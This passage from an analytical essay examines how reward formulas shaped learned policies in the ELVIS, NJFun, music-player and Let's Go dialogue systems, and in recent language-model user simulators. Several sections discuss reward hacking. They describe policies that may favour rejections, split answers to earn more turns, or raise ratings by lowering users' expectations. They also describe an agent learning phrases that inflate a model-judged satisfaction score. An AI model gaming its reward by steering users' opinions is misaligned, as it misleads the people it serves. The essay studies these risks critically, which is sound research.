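### The same system with other formulas

Two earlier analyses of ELVIS data show how much the learned policy depends on the formula. *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies* (Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, 1998) used 232 calls, 108 comparing the two kinds of initiative and 124 comparing ways of reading and summarising. Fromer's thesis from the same year used the same number of calls from the two experiments but a longer formula.

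| | Formula | Variance explained | Initiative learned | Reading strategy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | 0.21 Comp + 0.47 MRS − 0.15 time | 38% | System | Read-First |
| Fromer | 0.25 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.34 time + 0.26 system turns + 0.20 rejections − 0.10 interruptions | 37% | System | Read-Summary-Only |
| Walker | 0.27 Comp + 0.54 MRS − 0.09 BargeIn% + 0.15 Rejection% | 39% | System | Read-First |

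All three formulas led to system initiative, but the best reading strategy seems to depend on the formula. With the shortest formula, Read-First had a value of 0.21 and Read-Summary-Only had 0.08. With Fromer's formula, at the same stage of the call, Read-First had 0.21 and Read-Summary-Only had 0.22. The formulas explain almost the same share of the variance, so the quality of the fit gives little reason to prefer one policy to the other. Neither of the two 1998 analyses tested its learned policies on new callers.

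Fromer found the positive weights on rejections and system turns "nonintuitive" and left them for future work. The weight on turns may have the same kind of explanation as the weight on rejections. If two calls take equally long, the one with more turns has a quicker back-and-forth, which callers may like. A learning system could increase its reward by breaking its answers into smaller pieces.

Fromer then gave ELVIS an extra reward for each state it passed through, to speed up learning. The formula for this reward gave rejections a weight of +0.23. The best reading strategy was now Read-First before the caller had completed any task and Read-Choice-Prompt afterwards. In folders with several messages, ELVIS rejected callers' utterances three times as often under these two strategies as under Read-Summary-Only.

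We would expect this result if ELVIS had learned to favour states in which it rejected people. It isn't proof, because the reward for each state also depended on recognition, turns and task progress, and the number of rejections over whole calls was similar for all three strategies. Fromer considered these results more reliable than those without the extra reward because the values had converged. But convergence means only that ELVIS had enough data to settle on a policy for that reward, which could happen just as well if the policy exploited a badly chosen weight.

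Walker notes that callers could complete the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so she would have expected the learning to find no difference between the strategies if she had used task completion as the reward. The preference for system initiative came from the rest of the formula, mainly recognition.

### How system initiative changes callers

System initiative raised the recognition score by changing how people spoke. The recogniser was the same in both versions, but callers who had just heard "Sender" and "Subject" tended to say one of them. ELVIS also had fewer possible sentences to choose from at each point. Walker describes this as the purpose of the strategy, which "guides the user into saying things that the system is more likely to understand".

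In training, callers using the system-initiative strategy had fewer rejections and fell silent less often than those using the mixed-initiative strategy, but their calls took about 43 seconds longer.

There is no sign that system-initiative callers found the right information more often. In the 108 calls that compared system initiative with mixed initiative, Walker and colleagues measured objective success at a kappa of 0.81 for system initiative and 0.83 for mixed initiative. Perceived success was higher with system initiative, where 83% of callers said they had completed the task, compared with 78% with mixed initiative. These differences are small and may be due to chance. But on these figures, using perceived success in the reward gave system initiative a small advantage that objective success would not have.

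An earlier, smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* (1997), Walker, Hindle and colleagues had 12 people carry out three tasks each, with six people using each kind of initiative. Recognition was much better under system initiative (0.90 against 0.72), but neither task success nor total satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

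System initiative could also raise the survey score more directly, through the questions about knowing what to say and about ELVIS working as expected. Callers who have just heard that they can say "Read" or "Summarize" know what to say, and ELVIS then does what they expect. Each answer is scored from 1 to 5, so these two questions could change the total by up to eight points, while the whole difference between system and mixed initiative in training was 3.9 points. Walker doesn't break that difference down by question, so we can't tell how much of it came from these two.

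Knowing what to say is useful to a caller, so a survey can fairly count it towards satisfaction. The problem arises when the survey answers help determine a reward. ELVIS learned from the formula, not directly from the survey, but the survey determined the formula's weights. If ELVIS's instructions on what to say both raised callers' ratings and made callers easier to recognise, the regression would attribute some of the instructions' effect to recognition. The weight of 0.54 on MRS would then be too high for a system that improved recognition in some other way, such as with a better microphone.

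### Callers who gain experience

Walker lists the callers' inexperience among the limits of her experiment. They were novices who made a few short calls, whereas people who relied on ELVIS for their email would use it many times. She writes that users' preferences might change as they became more expert, so "the performance function might change over time". Walker and colleagues had made the same remark in 1998.

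Experience could affect the results in two ways. Practised callers might phrase their requests well enough for ELVIS to understand them under mixed initiative too. That would raise MRS, which is already in the formula, so ELVIS could learn to change its policy if it kept collecting calls and trying both strategies. But practised callers might also grow to resent hearing the same list of options every morning, and detecting that would take new ratings, as it would with any fitted formula.

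Walker treats expertise as something callers gain with time and does not discuss how the policy might affect what they learn. Fromer expected that experienced users might prefer mixed initiative because it gives them more control. To gain that kind of experience, callers would have to practise making requests in full sentences, but those who only hear "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help" have little reason to try. After a year with the learned policy, they might still do better under system initiative, and retraining on their calls would then lead ELVIS to keep it.

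## NJFun: rewarding completed tasks while users learn the system

NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, learned from whether it had completed the caller's task, whereas ELVIS learned from a formula that predicted callers' satisfaction. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes how NJFun was trained and tested. The four authors, including Walker, had earlier based TOOT's reward on a survey question. They also surveyed NJFun's callers, but did not use the answers in the reward.

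Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, while callers' ratings hardly changed. The entire increase in completion came from people's third to sixth calls, which suggests that the learned policy suited callers who already knew the system.

### What NJFun could choose

NJFun searched its database by type of activity, place and time of day. In one call, a user asked for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. NJFun asked two yes-or-no questions to confirm the town and the time, then named a winery.

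It had to learn when to ask such questions and when to move on without checking. It also had to learn how much initiative to leave to the caller:

| | Example | What the recogniser could accept |
|---|---|---|
| User initiative | "How may I help you?" | Any of the three facts |
| Mixed initiative | A request for the activity, adding that the caller can also give the place and time | Any of the three facts |
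| System initiative | "What time of the day do you want to go?" | Only the fact requested |

(Walker's ELVIS experiment used "mixed initiative" for an open greeting like the one in the first row.)

NJFun had two options in each of 42 states, which gives 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies. The states recorded details such as which fact NJFun was working on, how confident the recogniser was and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. They did not record how often the caller had used NJFun before.

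### A strict measure of success

The reward was +1 if NJFun searched for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers could calculate this from the logs because they knew each caller's task. A companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), lists user satisfaction and, for commercial systems, sales figures as other natural choices of reward.

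Callers can raise this reward by learning to phrase requests in a way NJFun understands, but then they also get the right information.

The measure is strict. One caller wanted historic sites in Stanhope that were open in the morning. NJFun first interpreted this as a request for a zoo, then got the activity and time right but never the town, so it searched the whole state. It found 11 sites and read out three, and the caller declined to hear more and rated the call "bad". The reward was −1, although the full list may have included the site the caller wanted. Singh and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, which gives a point for each correct fact and −1 overall if any fact is wrong. This call would score 2 out of 3.

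### Completion rose and ratings did not

The callers were AT&T employees who had no part in the project, and all of them were given the same six tasks. For training, 54 of them made 311 calls in which NJFun picked its options at random. The researchers calculated the best policy from these calls, much as Walker had done for ELVIS. Then 21 new callers made 124 calls to a version that followed this policy.

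The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and asked more directive questions if that failed. It mostly asked callers to confirm a fact when the recogniser's confidence was low. ELVIS, by contrast, had learned to use system initiative. The different rewards may partly explain this, since the ELVIS formula gave so much weight to recognition. But ELVIS also had to keep the same kind of initiative for a whole call, whereas NJFun could switch after an unclear answer.

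| | Scale | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | | 52% | 64% | .059 |
| Score with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | .029 |
| Overall feedback (bad, so-so, good) | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | .42 |
| Easy to find the place I wanted | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 |
| Knew what I could say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 |
| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 |
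| Would use NJFun regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 |

The rise in completion falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, but the rise in the more lenient score is significant. As with ELVIS, the comparison with random choices also favours the learned policy. Eleven training calls happened to follow a simple policy of always using user initiative and always confirming. Seven of them (64%) succeeded, the same rate as for the learned policy in the test. Eleven calls are far too few to show that the two policies are equally good, but the experiment does not show that the learned one is better.

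In Singh and colleagues' own comparison, which uses only training calls, the learned policy succeeded in 10 of 12, but its advantage over the simple policy was not significant (p = .30). Their model had predicted a completion rate of about 77% for the learned policy, well above the 64% in the test. Such overestimates are common when a program picks the best of very many options from limited data, because it tends to pick an option whose estimated value is too high.

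### Success as a stand-in for satisfaction

The experiment was too small for the table to show that callers don't care whether they succeed. If callers rated a completed call one point higher than a failed one on each of the four five-point questions, 12 more completed calls in every 100 would raise the average total by only about half a point. *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* (Litman, Kearns and colleagues, 2000), another companion paper, reports an average total of 13.38 out of 20 in training and 13.29 in the test (p = .86). That p-value implies a margin of error of about one point either way, so the researchers could easily have missed a rise of half a point.

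Success might also go up without satisfaction for two reasons. The reward was the same whether a call reached the right winery in 3 turns or 11, so training did not discourage tedious confirmations. Callers may not have known that NJFun was succeeding more often. The survey asked whether they had completed the task, but Singh and colleagues do not include the answers in their comparison.

The task completion results show that the learning probably benefited callers, but the researchers would have concluded that it had achieved nothing if they had looked only at user ratings.

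On all five questions, however, a smaller share of test callers than training callers gave extremely good or extremely bad answers. Singh and colleagues call this "a curious move to the middle effect" and have no firm explanation for it. The random choices made during training may have produced a wider mix of good and bad calls. Training callers may also have used more of the scale because they believed they were comparing versions. Their instructions, printed in a 2000 draft of *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, said that they would speak to a different version of NJFun each time.

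### A policy for people who have called before

The effect of the learned policy depended on the task:

| | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 66% | 55% | < .3 |
| Tasks 3 to 6 | 46% | 69% | < .001 |

The drop on the first two tasks could well be chance, but the difference between the two rows is harder to dismiss as chance, because a test of whether the policy's effect varied by task was significant (p < .01).

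Singh and colleagues suggest that callers' growing expertise explains it. *Assessing User Expertise in Spoken Dialog System Interactions* (2017) defines expertise as knowledge of a system's capabilities and experience of using it. Earlier work by Kamm, Litman and Walker suggested that novices do about as well as experts after only two tasks, so Singh and colleagues counted callers as novices for tasks 1 and 2 and as experts from task 3 onwards. Previous experience with other spoken dialogue systems made no significant difference to the results.

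A policy can come to suit such experts without anybody intending it. In an invented example, the open greeting leads to success for 40% of novices and 70% of experts, and the directive greeting for 60% of novices and 55% of experts. If each person calls six times, about a third of the training calls come from novices. The open greeting then succeeds in 60% of calls overall and the directive greeting in about 57%, so the system learns to use the open greeting for everybody. If each person had called only once, it would have learned to use the directive greeting. NJFun couldn't learn a separate greeting for novices because its states did not distinguish them from experts.

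Singh and colleagues recognise the problem. They think the learned policy suits a system that people use repeatedly, but write that it "might need to be retrained" if most users are novices. Like Walker in her ELVIS paper, however, they do not discuss how the policy might affect what callers learn.

NJFun's reward was calculated separately for each call, so teaching callers something could increase the reward only if it helped them within the same call. For example, a prompt might show the caller how to answer the next question. A designer could also reward teaching that helps in later calls by adding up the rewards from all of a person's calls. NJFun might then learn to teach people how to complete their tasks. If the reward were user ratings instead of task completion, it might also learn to raise those ratings by lowering people's expectations.

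If callers get better with practice, as the expertise explanation holds, completion should have risen during training as well, but it fell from 66% on the first two tasks to 46% on the rest. The later tasks may have been harder. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of practice from the content of the tasks.

Training callers may also have had little chance to learn the system, since NJFun might start one call with an open question and the next with a directive one. Test callers had the same policy every time. Part of the 23-point gain on the later tasks may therefore come from NJFun's consistency, in which case almost any fixed policy would have produced some of it. Testing this would require another group of callers using a fixed, hand-designed policy, with the tasks in varying order.

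Six calls also give users little time to learn a system. For *Preliminary Study of a Learning Effect on Users*, Hara, Shirose and colleagues (2005) ran long field experiments with a spoken music retrieval system and found that users changed their strategy for talking to it over time. A policy fitted to people's first six calls may therefore suit them less well after fifty calls.

### Teaching callers before they call

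In *From Novice to Expert*, Kamm, Litman and Walker (1998) tried to create expertise directly by giving people a web tutorial before they used a spoken email system. The tutorial efficiently taught users what they could do with the system and improved their experience and their opinion of it.

A tutorial of this kind changes how callers behave, but it can also help them. Callers who know the commands are more likely to reach the right message, and a few minutes of instruction may be worthwhile for someone who checks email by phone every day. Callers also know they are being taught and can skip the tutorial. It is much harder for them to notice a prompt that a system has learned to use because it changes how people answer.

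A tutorial can raise a caller's rating of "I knew what I could say" even if the caller never finds the message, so higher ratings do not show how much the tutorial helped. To measure that, researchers have to compare objective success on the same tasks with and without the tutorial.

Even if success rises, the caller has done some of the work that a better system could have done. A company whose recogniser fails on ordinary requests can improve the recogniser or teach customers to avoid those requests, and both may raise task completion by the same amount. Similarly, if new callers really did do worse with NJFun's learned policy, its designers could retrain the system on first calls or give new callers a tutorial so that they spoke like the people the policy suited. But a tutorial doesn't help callers who skip it, and many people would rather go straight to the system.

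## An in-car music player trained on simulated users

ELVIS and NJFun learned from hundreds of calls to working systems, so researchers had to build each system before it could learn what to say. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon (2011) describe how to learn a policy before a system exists. They had people act as a music player for drivers, used the recordings to build a simulated user and a reward, and trained a policy on about 20,000 simulated dialogues. Real users rated this policy higher than one that imitated the human players.

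The policy could get a higher reward from mistakes in the simulation, but not from changing the user's opinions, because the simulated user had none.

### People playing the machine

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human (the "wizard") plays the system while the user believes it is a machine. In this study, 21 people steered a driving simulator while six wizards helped them find songs in a large database. A synthetic voice read out the wizards' replies, and the wizards could also show search results on a screen. To imitate recognition errors, a program deleted words from 40% of the users' utterances before the wizards saw them.

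The wizards had to decide when to stop asking questions and present the results, and whether to read them out or display them. They often chose badly. When one user asked for "Layla", the wizard displayed 142 versions, which the user ignored. Another wizard found four songs called "Smile" but did not display them until the user asked. Users said that long lists distracted them from driving, and they tended to give longer dialogues lower ratings.

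Rieser and Lemon also built a baseline policy that imitates the average wizard. It reads out up to three results and displays any larger number. They found no pattern in when the wizards presented results, so the baseline presents them 48% of the time, the wizards' overall rate. This makes it a fairly weak comparison, since its timing is close to a coin toss.

### A reward fitted to the ratings

The reward came from a PARADISE-style regression on the users' survey answers. It predicts "task ease", the average of two answers about how easy the task was and whether the user had trouble finding the information:

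Task ease = −20.2 × dialogue length + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × multimodal score

Length is the number of turns. The multimodal score is the average of four survey answers about how well the system combined speech and screen. The researchers measured task completion from their own annotations of the recordings. During training, the program instead deducted points for any detail the user had not confirmed, because it had a 30% chance of being wrong.

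The formula explains only 14% of the variance in task ease, compared with 39% of the variance in satisfaction for Walker's ELVIS formula.

A simulated user cannot fill in a survey, so Rieser and Lemon fitted curves that predict the multimodal score from the number of results presented. These curves are the non-linear part of the reward. For displayed lists, the score rises to a maximum at 14.8 items and then falls more and more steeply. For spoken lists, it falls in a straight line and is negative from four items onwards. The curves cross at three items.

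With these curves in place of survey answers, a list of ten songs always earned the same score, whatever the system had said beforehand.

### Building the simulated user

At the start of each dialogue, the program picks a song at random from a database of 438 as the simulated user's goal. At each turn, the simulated user gives a new detail of that song, repeats an earlier one, answers yes or no, or gives a different detail from the one requested. The probability of each action depends on what the system has just done and comes from the wizard recordings. To simulate misunderstandings, the user rejects 30% of what the system asks it to confirm.

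The recordings were so few that a quarter of the possible pairs of system action and user reply never occurred in them. A policy trained only on the observed pairs might fail when a real user did something new, so for training Rieser and Lemon grouped similar system actions and pooled the replies to them.

Rieser and Lemon tested the policy on a second simulated user that stayed closer to the recorded frequencies. This precaution matters because, as Schatzmann and colleagues report, a policy can do well with the simulated user it was trained on and fail with a better one. But both simulated users were built from the same recordings, so they could share the same faults.

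### What the policy learned

The system tracks which of four details it has (genre, artist, album and title), which the user has confirmed, and how many songs match. It learned with a variant of SARSA, a method similar to Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the system takes next instead of the best available one.

The learned policy asks questions until the list of matching songs is short enough, and immediately presents it. When one real user asked for blues, the system found 175 songs and asked for an artist. The user named the album *Desire* instead, which left ten songs. The system displayed them, and the user clicked on one.

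The researchers ran 500 test dialogues in simulation. Then 17 people did 12 tasks each, using both policies in turn, while counting objects in a driving simulation. They typed their requests so that speech recognition errors would not affect their ratings.

| | Baseline, simulated users | Learned, simulated users | Baseline, real users | Learned, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8.42 | 5.9 | 5.86 | 5.07 |
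| Items displayed | 61.37 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.73 |
| Items read out | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.29 | 1.2 |
| Reward | −1,741.3 | 44.06 | −628.2 | 37.62 |

The differences in turns, displayed items and reward are significant both in simulation and with real users. However, the size of the reward difference means little, because the curve for displayed lists gives absurd values for very long lists. In one test dialogue, the baseline displayed 175 blues songs and ended with a reward of −6,577. That list lowered the reward more than 300 extra turns would have. Rieser and Lemon write that the learned policy gained "almost 18 times more reward" with real users, but a ratio has no clear meaning when one of the rewards is negative.

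The users' own ratings, on a scale up to 7, are easier to interpret:

| | Baseline | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Multimodal presentation | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Spoken presentation | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |

All five differences are significant (p < .001). Users completed almost all the tasks, so the learned policy had little room to improve task success. But with it they needed fewer turns, looked at much shorter lists and asked for help less often, which suggests that they gave higher ratings because the service was better. Changes in the users are a less likely explanation, because everyone alternated between the two policies, and growing skill or leniency should have raised both sets of ratings by about the same amount.

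*Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008) also reports that task ease was 49% higher with the learned policy than with the original wizards. Compared with the baseline, a policy designed to copy the wizards, the rise was about 15%. Conditions were also easier than in the wizard study, because users now typed and no program deleted their words. On a common scale from 0 to 1, task ease was 0.53 with the wizards, 0.63 with the baseline and 0.79 with the learned policy. The baseline's rise was not significant, and Rieser and Lemon conclude that the learned policy itself accounts for the improvement. But the baseline achieved more than a third of the increase from the wizards to the learned policy, so the easier conditions may have contributed.

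### Real users adapted to the worse policy

The simulation overstated the learned policy's advantage over the baseline. The learned policy shortened dialogues by an average of 2.5 turns with simulated users but only 0.8 with real users, mainly because real users did much better with the baseline than simulated users had. In their 2008 paper, Rieser and Lemon write that real users "intelligently adapt to poor policies". Real users tended to begin with the most specific detail they had, such as the album, which narrowed the search quickly. The simulated users gave details in a default order and mostly answered whatever question the system had asked.

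When users adapt to a poor policy, they make it look better than it is. A simulated user that never adapts avoids this problem, but it can lead designers to reject a simple policy that real people would have used successfully.

### Does the formula hold for new users?

Rieser and Lemon (2008), in *Automatic Learning and Evaluation of User-Centered Objective Functions for Dialogue System Optimisation*, tested whether their formula still held under the new policy by fitting it again to the new users' ratings. They concluded that the original formula predicts ratings accurately although it fits its own data poorly. The 2011 article gives these results:

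| Data | Formula for task ease | Variance explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard study | 1.58 + 0.12 completion + 0.09 multimodal score − 0.20 length | 12% |
| Baseline, real users | 3.50 + 0.54 multimodal score − 0.34 length | 55% |
| Learned policy, real users | 3.80 + 0.49 multimodal score − 0.36 length | 48% |

(The first formula is the one used for training, divided by 100 and with a constant added.)

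The formulas for the two policies are nearly identical, and each predicts the other policy's ratings well. The baseline's formula predicted ratings of the learned policy with a typical error of 1.03 points, slightly less than the 1.06 for the learned policy's own formula. This is good evidence that the formula still works when the policy changes. But the same 17 people gave both sets of ratings in the same experiment, so the result does not show that the formula would work for other people or after months of use.

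The evidence is weaker for the formula used to train the policy. The 2011 article shows that this formula has the same general pattern as the later two, but does not report how well it predicts the new users' ratings. Within the wizard study, its typical error was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, which Rieser and Lemon consider comparably good. But the formula explains 12% of the variance, so its error is only about 6% smaller than the error from predicting the average rating for everybody.

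The multimodal score also makes the later formulas look better than they might be as rewards. It comes from the same survey as task ease, so a user who gives generous answers throughout will raise both scores. Training used the length of the list in place of the multimodal score, and the new formulas don't test that substitution.

Task completion dropped out of the later formulas because nearly everyone succeeded, which left the regression too few failures to estimate how failure affects satisfaction. If a designer used one of these formulas as the next reward, the system would not be penalized for failing a task quickly. Rieser and Lemon consider the later formulas more reliable estimates of what users want, which may be true as long as almost every task succeeds.

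### Nothing to gain from changing opinions

Suppose a designer is choosing between three ways for a music player to begin a search, and the training reward is 100 minus 20 for every turn.

| Opening | Turns, simulated users | Training reward | Turns, real users | Rating, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one detail at a time | 4 | 20 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Warn that searches often fail, then do the same | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.4 |
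| Ask for all four details at once | 2 | 60 | 6 | 3.9 |

A system that learned from real users' ratings would choose to give the warning. The warning lowers people's expectations, so they are pleased when the search works, even though they wait a turn longer for the same song. With a simulated user, the warning only adds a turn.

But the system trained in simulation would ask for everything at once, because the simulated user answers four questions as easily as one. Real people forget some of the questions, and the speech recogniser makes mistakes on their long answers. Neither system would choose the first opening, even though it gets real users their song soonest.

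The third opening is based on a real result. Schatzmann and colleagues examined policies learned with several simulated users and found that every policy had the system request all missing details in a single turn. None of the simulated users had a good model of how cooperation declines as the number of questions grows. Rieser and Lemon's system could request only one detail at a time, so it could not exploit this fault.

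The simulated user's reply depends on the system's last action, so a policy trained in simulation can still learn to influence users by asking questions that lead to more useful replies. But training does not reward it for lowering their standards. Rieser and Lemon used simulation because they had little data, and this protection was a by-product. It could disappear under their plan to keep training the system after release on preferences gathered from its users.

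Schatzmann and colleagues wanted a better model of how a system's behaviour changes what the user is trying to do. Making simulated users more realistic in this way could also bring back the music player's incentive to steer people towards songs that are easy to find.

### Simulated users built from language models

Many recent simulated users are language models that write whole replies, often from a description of the person they should play. *HumanLM* (2026) criticises most of them for imitating the wording of users' replies without capturing the opinions and emotions behind it. It trains a simulated user to represent those opinions and emotions explicitly.

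Some simulators now include feelings that the system can influence. *AutoSim* (2026) models a searcher's satisfaction, frustration and patience, but the satisfaction depends on how relevant a language model judges the search results to be. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) tests whether a counsellor can increase a simulated client's readiness to change, which depends on what the counsellor says. Both papers use their simulators for evaluation.

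*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains a customer service agent with a simulated customer that returns a satisfaction rating with each reply. A language model produces the rating from the conversation so far, so the agent can change it by what it says as well as by what it does for the customer. An agent rewarded for this rating could raise it by lowering the customer's expectations, as in the invented example. It could also learn phrases that raise the rating without helping real customers.

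*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also trains an assistant with simulated users, but it measures satisfaction by having another language model check the assistant's answers against a list of requirements. This score does not depend on how the user feels, so making a user easier to please would not improve it.

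## Let's Go: prompting callers to use words the system understands

Let's Go was a telephone line that gave Pittsburgh bus times when the transit authority's operators were off duty. ELVIS ended up steering what callers said because its reward favoured system initiative. The Let's Go researchers did this deliberately, wording prompts so that callers would answer in ways the speech recogniser could handle. Callers often followed the prompts, and some wordings made their replies easier for the system to understand. There is much less evidence that the prompts helped more callers find their bus.

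### Why designers wanted callers to change

*Let's go public! taking a spoken dialog system to the real world* (Raux, Langner and colleagues, 2005) describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) adapted a research system for the general public. The system took about 20,000 calls in its first year. Before it launched, people who called at night heard a recording telling them to call back during business hours.

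Let's Go asked for a departure place, a destination and a travel time, and confirmed each one. It could also accept a bus route number. A successful call needed at least six turns.

The recogniser performed poorly with real callers. Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006) transcribed 586 calls from the first month for *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, averaged 64% per call. The success rate fell in almost a straight line as the error rate rose. Retraining the recogniser on the transcribed calls barely helped.

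If a recogniser can't reliably recognise what callers say, a designer can try to get them to use different words. Short answers contain fewer words to get wrong, and a recogniser is more accurate on words it rates as likely. It also uses the surrounding words, so its chance of recognising "Oakland" depends on whether the caller says "Oakland" or "going to Oakland".

Stoyanchev and Stent (2009), in *Lexical and Syntactic Priming and Their Impact in Deployed Spoken Dialog Systems*, cite earlier findings that systems recognise speech more accurately when they accept only the item they have just asked for. They also cite findings that people complete more tasks, and complete them faster, with systems that accept freer replies. Prompts that influence callers' wording might combine the two advantages, because callers could still say what they liked but most would use wording the recogniser was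 designed to handle.

Non-native speakers may need this help more than other callers. In *Non-Native Users in the Let's Go!! Spoken Dialogue System*, Raux and Eskenazi (2004) studied the mismatch between how these callers phrased their requests and the phrasing the system expected. A prompt containing a phrase the system understands could save them several attempts.

### People copy a program's words

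Speakers tend to adopt each other's terms, which linguists call lexical entrainment. Lexical priming deliberately uses this tendency to get people to say certain words by saying those words first. People also copy the length of each other's remarks. One study of 61 of President Kennedy's news conferences found that he gave longer answers to longer questions.

Zoltan-Ford (1991) cites that study among her evidence in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*. She wanted to know whether people would imitate a computer program in the same way. She wrote that designers could tell users which words to use or restrict users' language "covertly".

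She had 48 adults from the Baltimore area run an inventory program by speech or typing. They believed the program understood everyday English, but a hidden human was interpreting their messages. One version of the program used terse phrases such as "Display product", and another used full sentences. Half the participants could word their requests however they liked. The others got an error message unless they used the program's own wording, a rule nobody had told them about.

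This is how often people's first attempt at a task matched the program's wording:

| | Terse program | Program using full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Any wording accepted | 51% | 19% |
| Only the program's wording accepted | 92% | 83% |

Copying alone therefore produced exact matches about half the time at best, and much of the matching was due to error messages. The measure is strict, since "please enter product" counts as a mismatch for "enter product". Among people who could use any wording, about 78% of messages contained the program's verb.

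The restricted participants' higher match rate came with an average of about ten rejected messages each over 30 tasks. Their satisfaction was the same after the session as before it, while the unrestricted participants' satisfaction rose. The rise is hard to interpret because participants rated computers in general beforehand and this program afterwards. But the question changed for both groups, so the change doesn't explain why only one group became more satisfied.

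In interviews, the restricted participants said they did not feel hampered. Some explained that computers lack people's vocabulary, so a program has to require some consistency. Their low expectations may have kept them from giving the program lower ratings.

Gustafson, Larsson and colleagues tested the same tendency in speech systems. *How do system questions influence lexical choices in user answers?* reports one experiment with a simulated tourist information service and another with a spoken questionnaire about holiday plans. Stoyanchev and Stent cite this work and Brennan's 1996 work as evidence that people adapt their words to computers. They also cite Sheeder and Balogh's 2003 study of priming in callers' responses for the idea that designers can word prompts to improve recognition and reduce timeouts. Tomko and Rosenfeld applied shaping to Speech Graffiti, a restricted language for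 talking to machines.

### An open and a directive question

In August and September 2005, Raux and colleagues tried three opening questions on about 1,000 calls each.

| Opening question | Length of first reply | Nothing understood in first reply | Calls completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which bus number or departure place do you want information for?" | 1.7 s | 32% | 54.9% |
| "What bus information are you looking for?" | 1.8 s | 29% | 52.4% |
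| "What can I do for you?" | 2.8 s | 53% | 51.5% |

When Let's Go asks "What can I do for you?", a caller might say "When is the next bus from CMU to downtown?" If the system recognises the whole question, it has both places and the time after one reply. If it recognises none of it, it plays a help message with examples of what to say. After a second failure, it asks for a bus number or departure place.

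If Let's Go asked the directive question at the start, the same caller would probably just say "CMU". That answer is easier to recognise, but the system would still have to ask for the destination and the time.

The results for the middle question, "What bus information are you looking for?", show how much depends on wording. The share of first replies from which the system could extract nothing was 24 percentage points lower than with "What can I do for you?", although only the question had changed and the system accepted the same broad range of requests. Many callers took the middle question to mean "Which route?" and replied with a number. The first version's better result might be due to a restriction on the system, which could recognise only bus numbers and places in the opening reply.

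Despite that large difference, the share of calls Let's Go completed did not differ significantly among the three questions, and calls lasted about 18 turns with each. One reason is that callers who failed with the open question soon got the directive one. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because the margin of error on the difference between the first and last questions is about plus or minus four percentage points.

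A system trained on Walker's ELVIS formula, which gives recognition by far the largest weight, would have had much more reason to avoid asking "What can I do for you?" than one rewarded, like NJFun, for completed calls.

### "Leaving" or "leave"

Stoyanchev and Stent varied the wording of later prompts in 2,184 Let's Go calls over two months, changing how the system asked for each place and how it confirmed what it had heard. The table gives the prompts for the departure place. The destination prompts used "going" or "go" in the same way, except in the third version, which asked for the "place of your arrival".

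| Request and confirmation | Verb in replies to requests | Verb in replies to confirmations | Departure place identified | Destination identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where are you leaving from?" / "Leaving from X, is this correct?" | 2.3% | 15.7% | 63.8% | 72.2% |
| "Where are you leaving from?" / "From X, is this correct?" | 1.9% | 3.9% | 61.0% | 77.4% |
| "What is the place of your departure?" / "X, is this correct?" | 0.7% | 6.4% | 61.5% | 74.5% |
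| "Where do you want to leave from?" / "You want to leave from X, is this correct?" | 2.4% | 10.8% | 66.0% | 82.0% |

Callers used verbs more often when the system did, and they tended to copy the form. When the prompts contained "leaving", 75% of callers who used the verb said "leaving" and the rest said "leave". When the prompts contained "leave", only 43% said "leaving". With neither form in the prompts, 61% did.

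This is clear evidence of copying, but it concerns only the 3% of replies to these prompts that contained both a place and one of the verbs. Most callers just said "Downtown" or "Yes".

The last version of the prompts had the highest identification rates. For destinations, its advantage over the first and third versions was statistically significant. Stoyanchev and Stent conclude that how callers adapt to prompts can affect recognition, and that designers can word prompts to guide callers into "producing utterances conducive to task success".

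The figures don't establish that copying caused the improvement. With the last version, only 2.4% of replies to requests contained a verb. Even if the verb had made all of those replies succeed, they could hardly account for a gain of ten percentage points in identified destinations. The new wording may have changed something else, such as how clearly callers spoke or how often they answered with a place. Chance may also have contributed, since the first two versions asked for the destination in identical words and their identification rates still differed by five points, a difference that was not significant.

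"Identified" also means only that the recogniser found some place in the reply. In a call that Stoyanchev and Stent reproduce, the caller said "Oakland" and the system asked "Going to Waterfront. Is this correct?", which counts as identifying a destination. They worked from the recogniser's output and not from transcripts, so they couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and they did not measure task success.

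### Deliberate mistakes about the time

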